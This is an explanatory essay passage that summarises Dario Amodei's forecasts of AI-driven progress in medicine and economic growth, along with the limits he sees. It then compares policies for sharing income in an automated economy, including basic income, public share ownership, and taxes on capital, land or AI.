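Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is one of the most detailed accounts of what abundant intelligence could achieve. He imagines AI that surpasses Nobel laureates in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that it could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. This might include preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by at least 95%, curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years.

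Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and often later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent, more than a shortage of experiments, holds these discoveries back, and that AI could make them at least ten times as fast.

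He also lists five factors that limit what extra intelligence can do:

1. The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next.
2. Some fields lack data. Cleverer particle physicists would still need a bigger accelerator to choose between their theories.
3. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
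4. People impose constraints through laws, habits and politics.
5. Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how densely a chip can compute.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. But he is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year.

Amodei mostly predicts better health, which would bring the world closer to meeting everyone's basic needs. He is less confident about poverty, because economies depend so much on human constraints. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology, and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's current income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, an income of about $2,000 per person would grow to $5,000 after five years and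 $12,400 after ten. China's figure is around $13,000, so ten years would not quite be enough, and population growth would add to the delay. Amodei has worked as a biologist but describes himself as only an informed amateur in development economics, and his case is stronger on medicine.

He finds it harder still to say how people would earn a living. He expects comparative advantage to keep them employed at first, especially in physical work. In the long run, he thinks AI will become so cheap and capable that comparative advantage will no longer be enough, and society will have to reorganise the economy. He suspects that a large basic income would be only a small part of the answer. A sequel in January 2026 dealt with the dangers of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his doubt that "our social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity" to handle such power.

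### Who would own the abundance?

An economy can be rich on average while most people in it have no income. Suppose machines do all the work in a society of ten people, produce $5 million of goods a year, and belong to one person. The average income is $500,000, but nine people have none. A 20% tax on the owner's income, shared equally among all ten, would give each of the nine $100,000 and leave the owner with $4.1 million. When machines produce that much, a modest tax can keep everyone comfortable, but only if somebody is able to collect it.

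Ownership is already very unequal. Growiec and colleagues cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. They expect nearly all income to go to the owners of physical capital, including chips and robots, if AI and robots could do every essential task. Wages now spread income widely because nobody can own more than one brain, but that effect would disappear.

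Governments would also lose much of their revenue, since they rely heavily on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that this could happen just when people most need support. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing the use of AI, takes a formula from their work for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

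Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP when workers receive 60% of income, 31% when they receive 45%, and 9% when they receive 10%.

**Cash transfers.** A universal basic income would pay everyone a regular sum without conditions. It is simple, and Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally found better well-being and only small reductions in work. But no country has adopted one permanently, and trials with outside funding can't show what would happen if a whole country had to fund the payments itself. The payments would also have to grow with the economy. If output grew 15% a year, a fixed payment would fall by about three quarters relative to average income in ten years.

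*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes a model in which a basic income without enough tax to fund it leads to runaway government debt. In the same model, a wealth tax lowers the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, while income tax combined with a basic income hardly changes it. A basic income could still help people in the second case, because a payment they spend on rent and food can raise their standard of living without adding to their wealth.

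**Shared ownership.** Universal basic capital would instead give everyone a share of the income from capital. One version would require large companies to transfer part of their stock to a public fund. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a similar proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for companies to pay tax in shares, which would make the public part-owners of AI firms. Payments to the public would rise automatically as capital grew. People would have to be barred from selling their shares, because many would otherwise sell when short of money and ownership would become concentrated again. Existing owners would resist giving up part of their companies and might move them abroad. The fund could discourage such moves by basing each company's contribution on its sales within the country.

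A fund might also buy the wrong assets. Growiec and colleagues expect AI software's share of income to shrink eventually, because programs are easy to copy while chips and robots have to be built. A fund that owned only AI developers would then pay out a shrinking share of the economy's income. Their prediction assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes to output, but a few developers with monopoly power could keep a much larger share.

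**Taxes on capital or compute.** Either scheme needs a source of money or shares, and taxing capital income is the most direct. The usual objections are that capital can move to another country and that investors will build fewer machines if they keep less of the profit. The second objection matters more if a shortage of machines is limiting growth. A land tax avoids the first objection because land can't move abroad, and it could raise a lot if land became one of the main scarce resources.

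Narrower taxes on robots, AI chips or tokens would target the industry that gains most at first, but a token tax would fall equally on a chatbot used for fun and an agent designing a new medicine. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend different tax treatment for AI services that people consume and AI that firms use to produce other things. They favour consumption taxes as the main source of revenue while AI is displacing workers. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but Anthropic had no input into the analysis. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) makes a case for taxing AI itself once office workers begin to consider manual jobs. If software's share of income later shrank, a token tax would raise little, so it looks more useful as a temporary measure.

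Growiec and colleagues conclude that inequality is most likely to fall permanently under shared ownership, or under a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. The two policies could give people the same incomes. They speculate that shared ownership would last longer, because owners who pay a tax every year have a continuing reason to evade it and lobby for smaller payments. This seems plausible, though a future government could also divert money from a public fund.

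Each of these policies would work better in some countries than in others. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, countries where the owners of AI are based, such as the United States, need almost the opposite response from countries that pay those owners from abroad, such as the United Kingdom. A poor country that imports all its AI and robots can tax what its residents buy, but it has little power over the profits of foreign companies. Whole countries could therefore miss out on global abundance unless richer ones chose to share it.

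**Human jobs that persist.** Some people think wages would remain an important source of income because customers, voters and courts will insist on human beings in certain roles. Total pay for these jobs could be high even if they were a small part of the economy. If output grew tenfold and 10% of income went to human workers, together they would earn as much as the whole economy produces now. Workers today receive about 60% of that. But a few star musicians and athletes might take much of the money, and people whose company or skills nobody wanted would need another way to get a share of what the machines produce.
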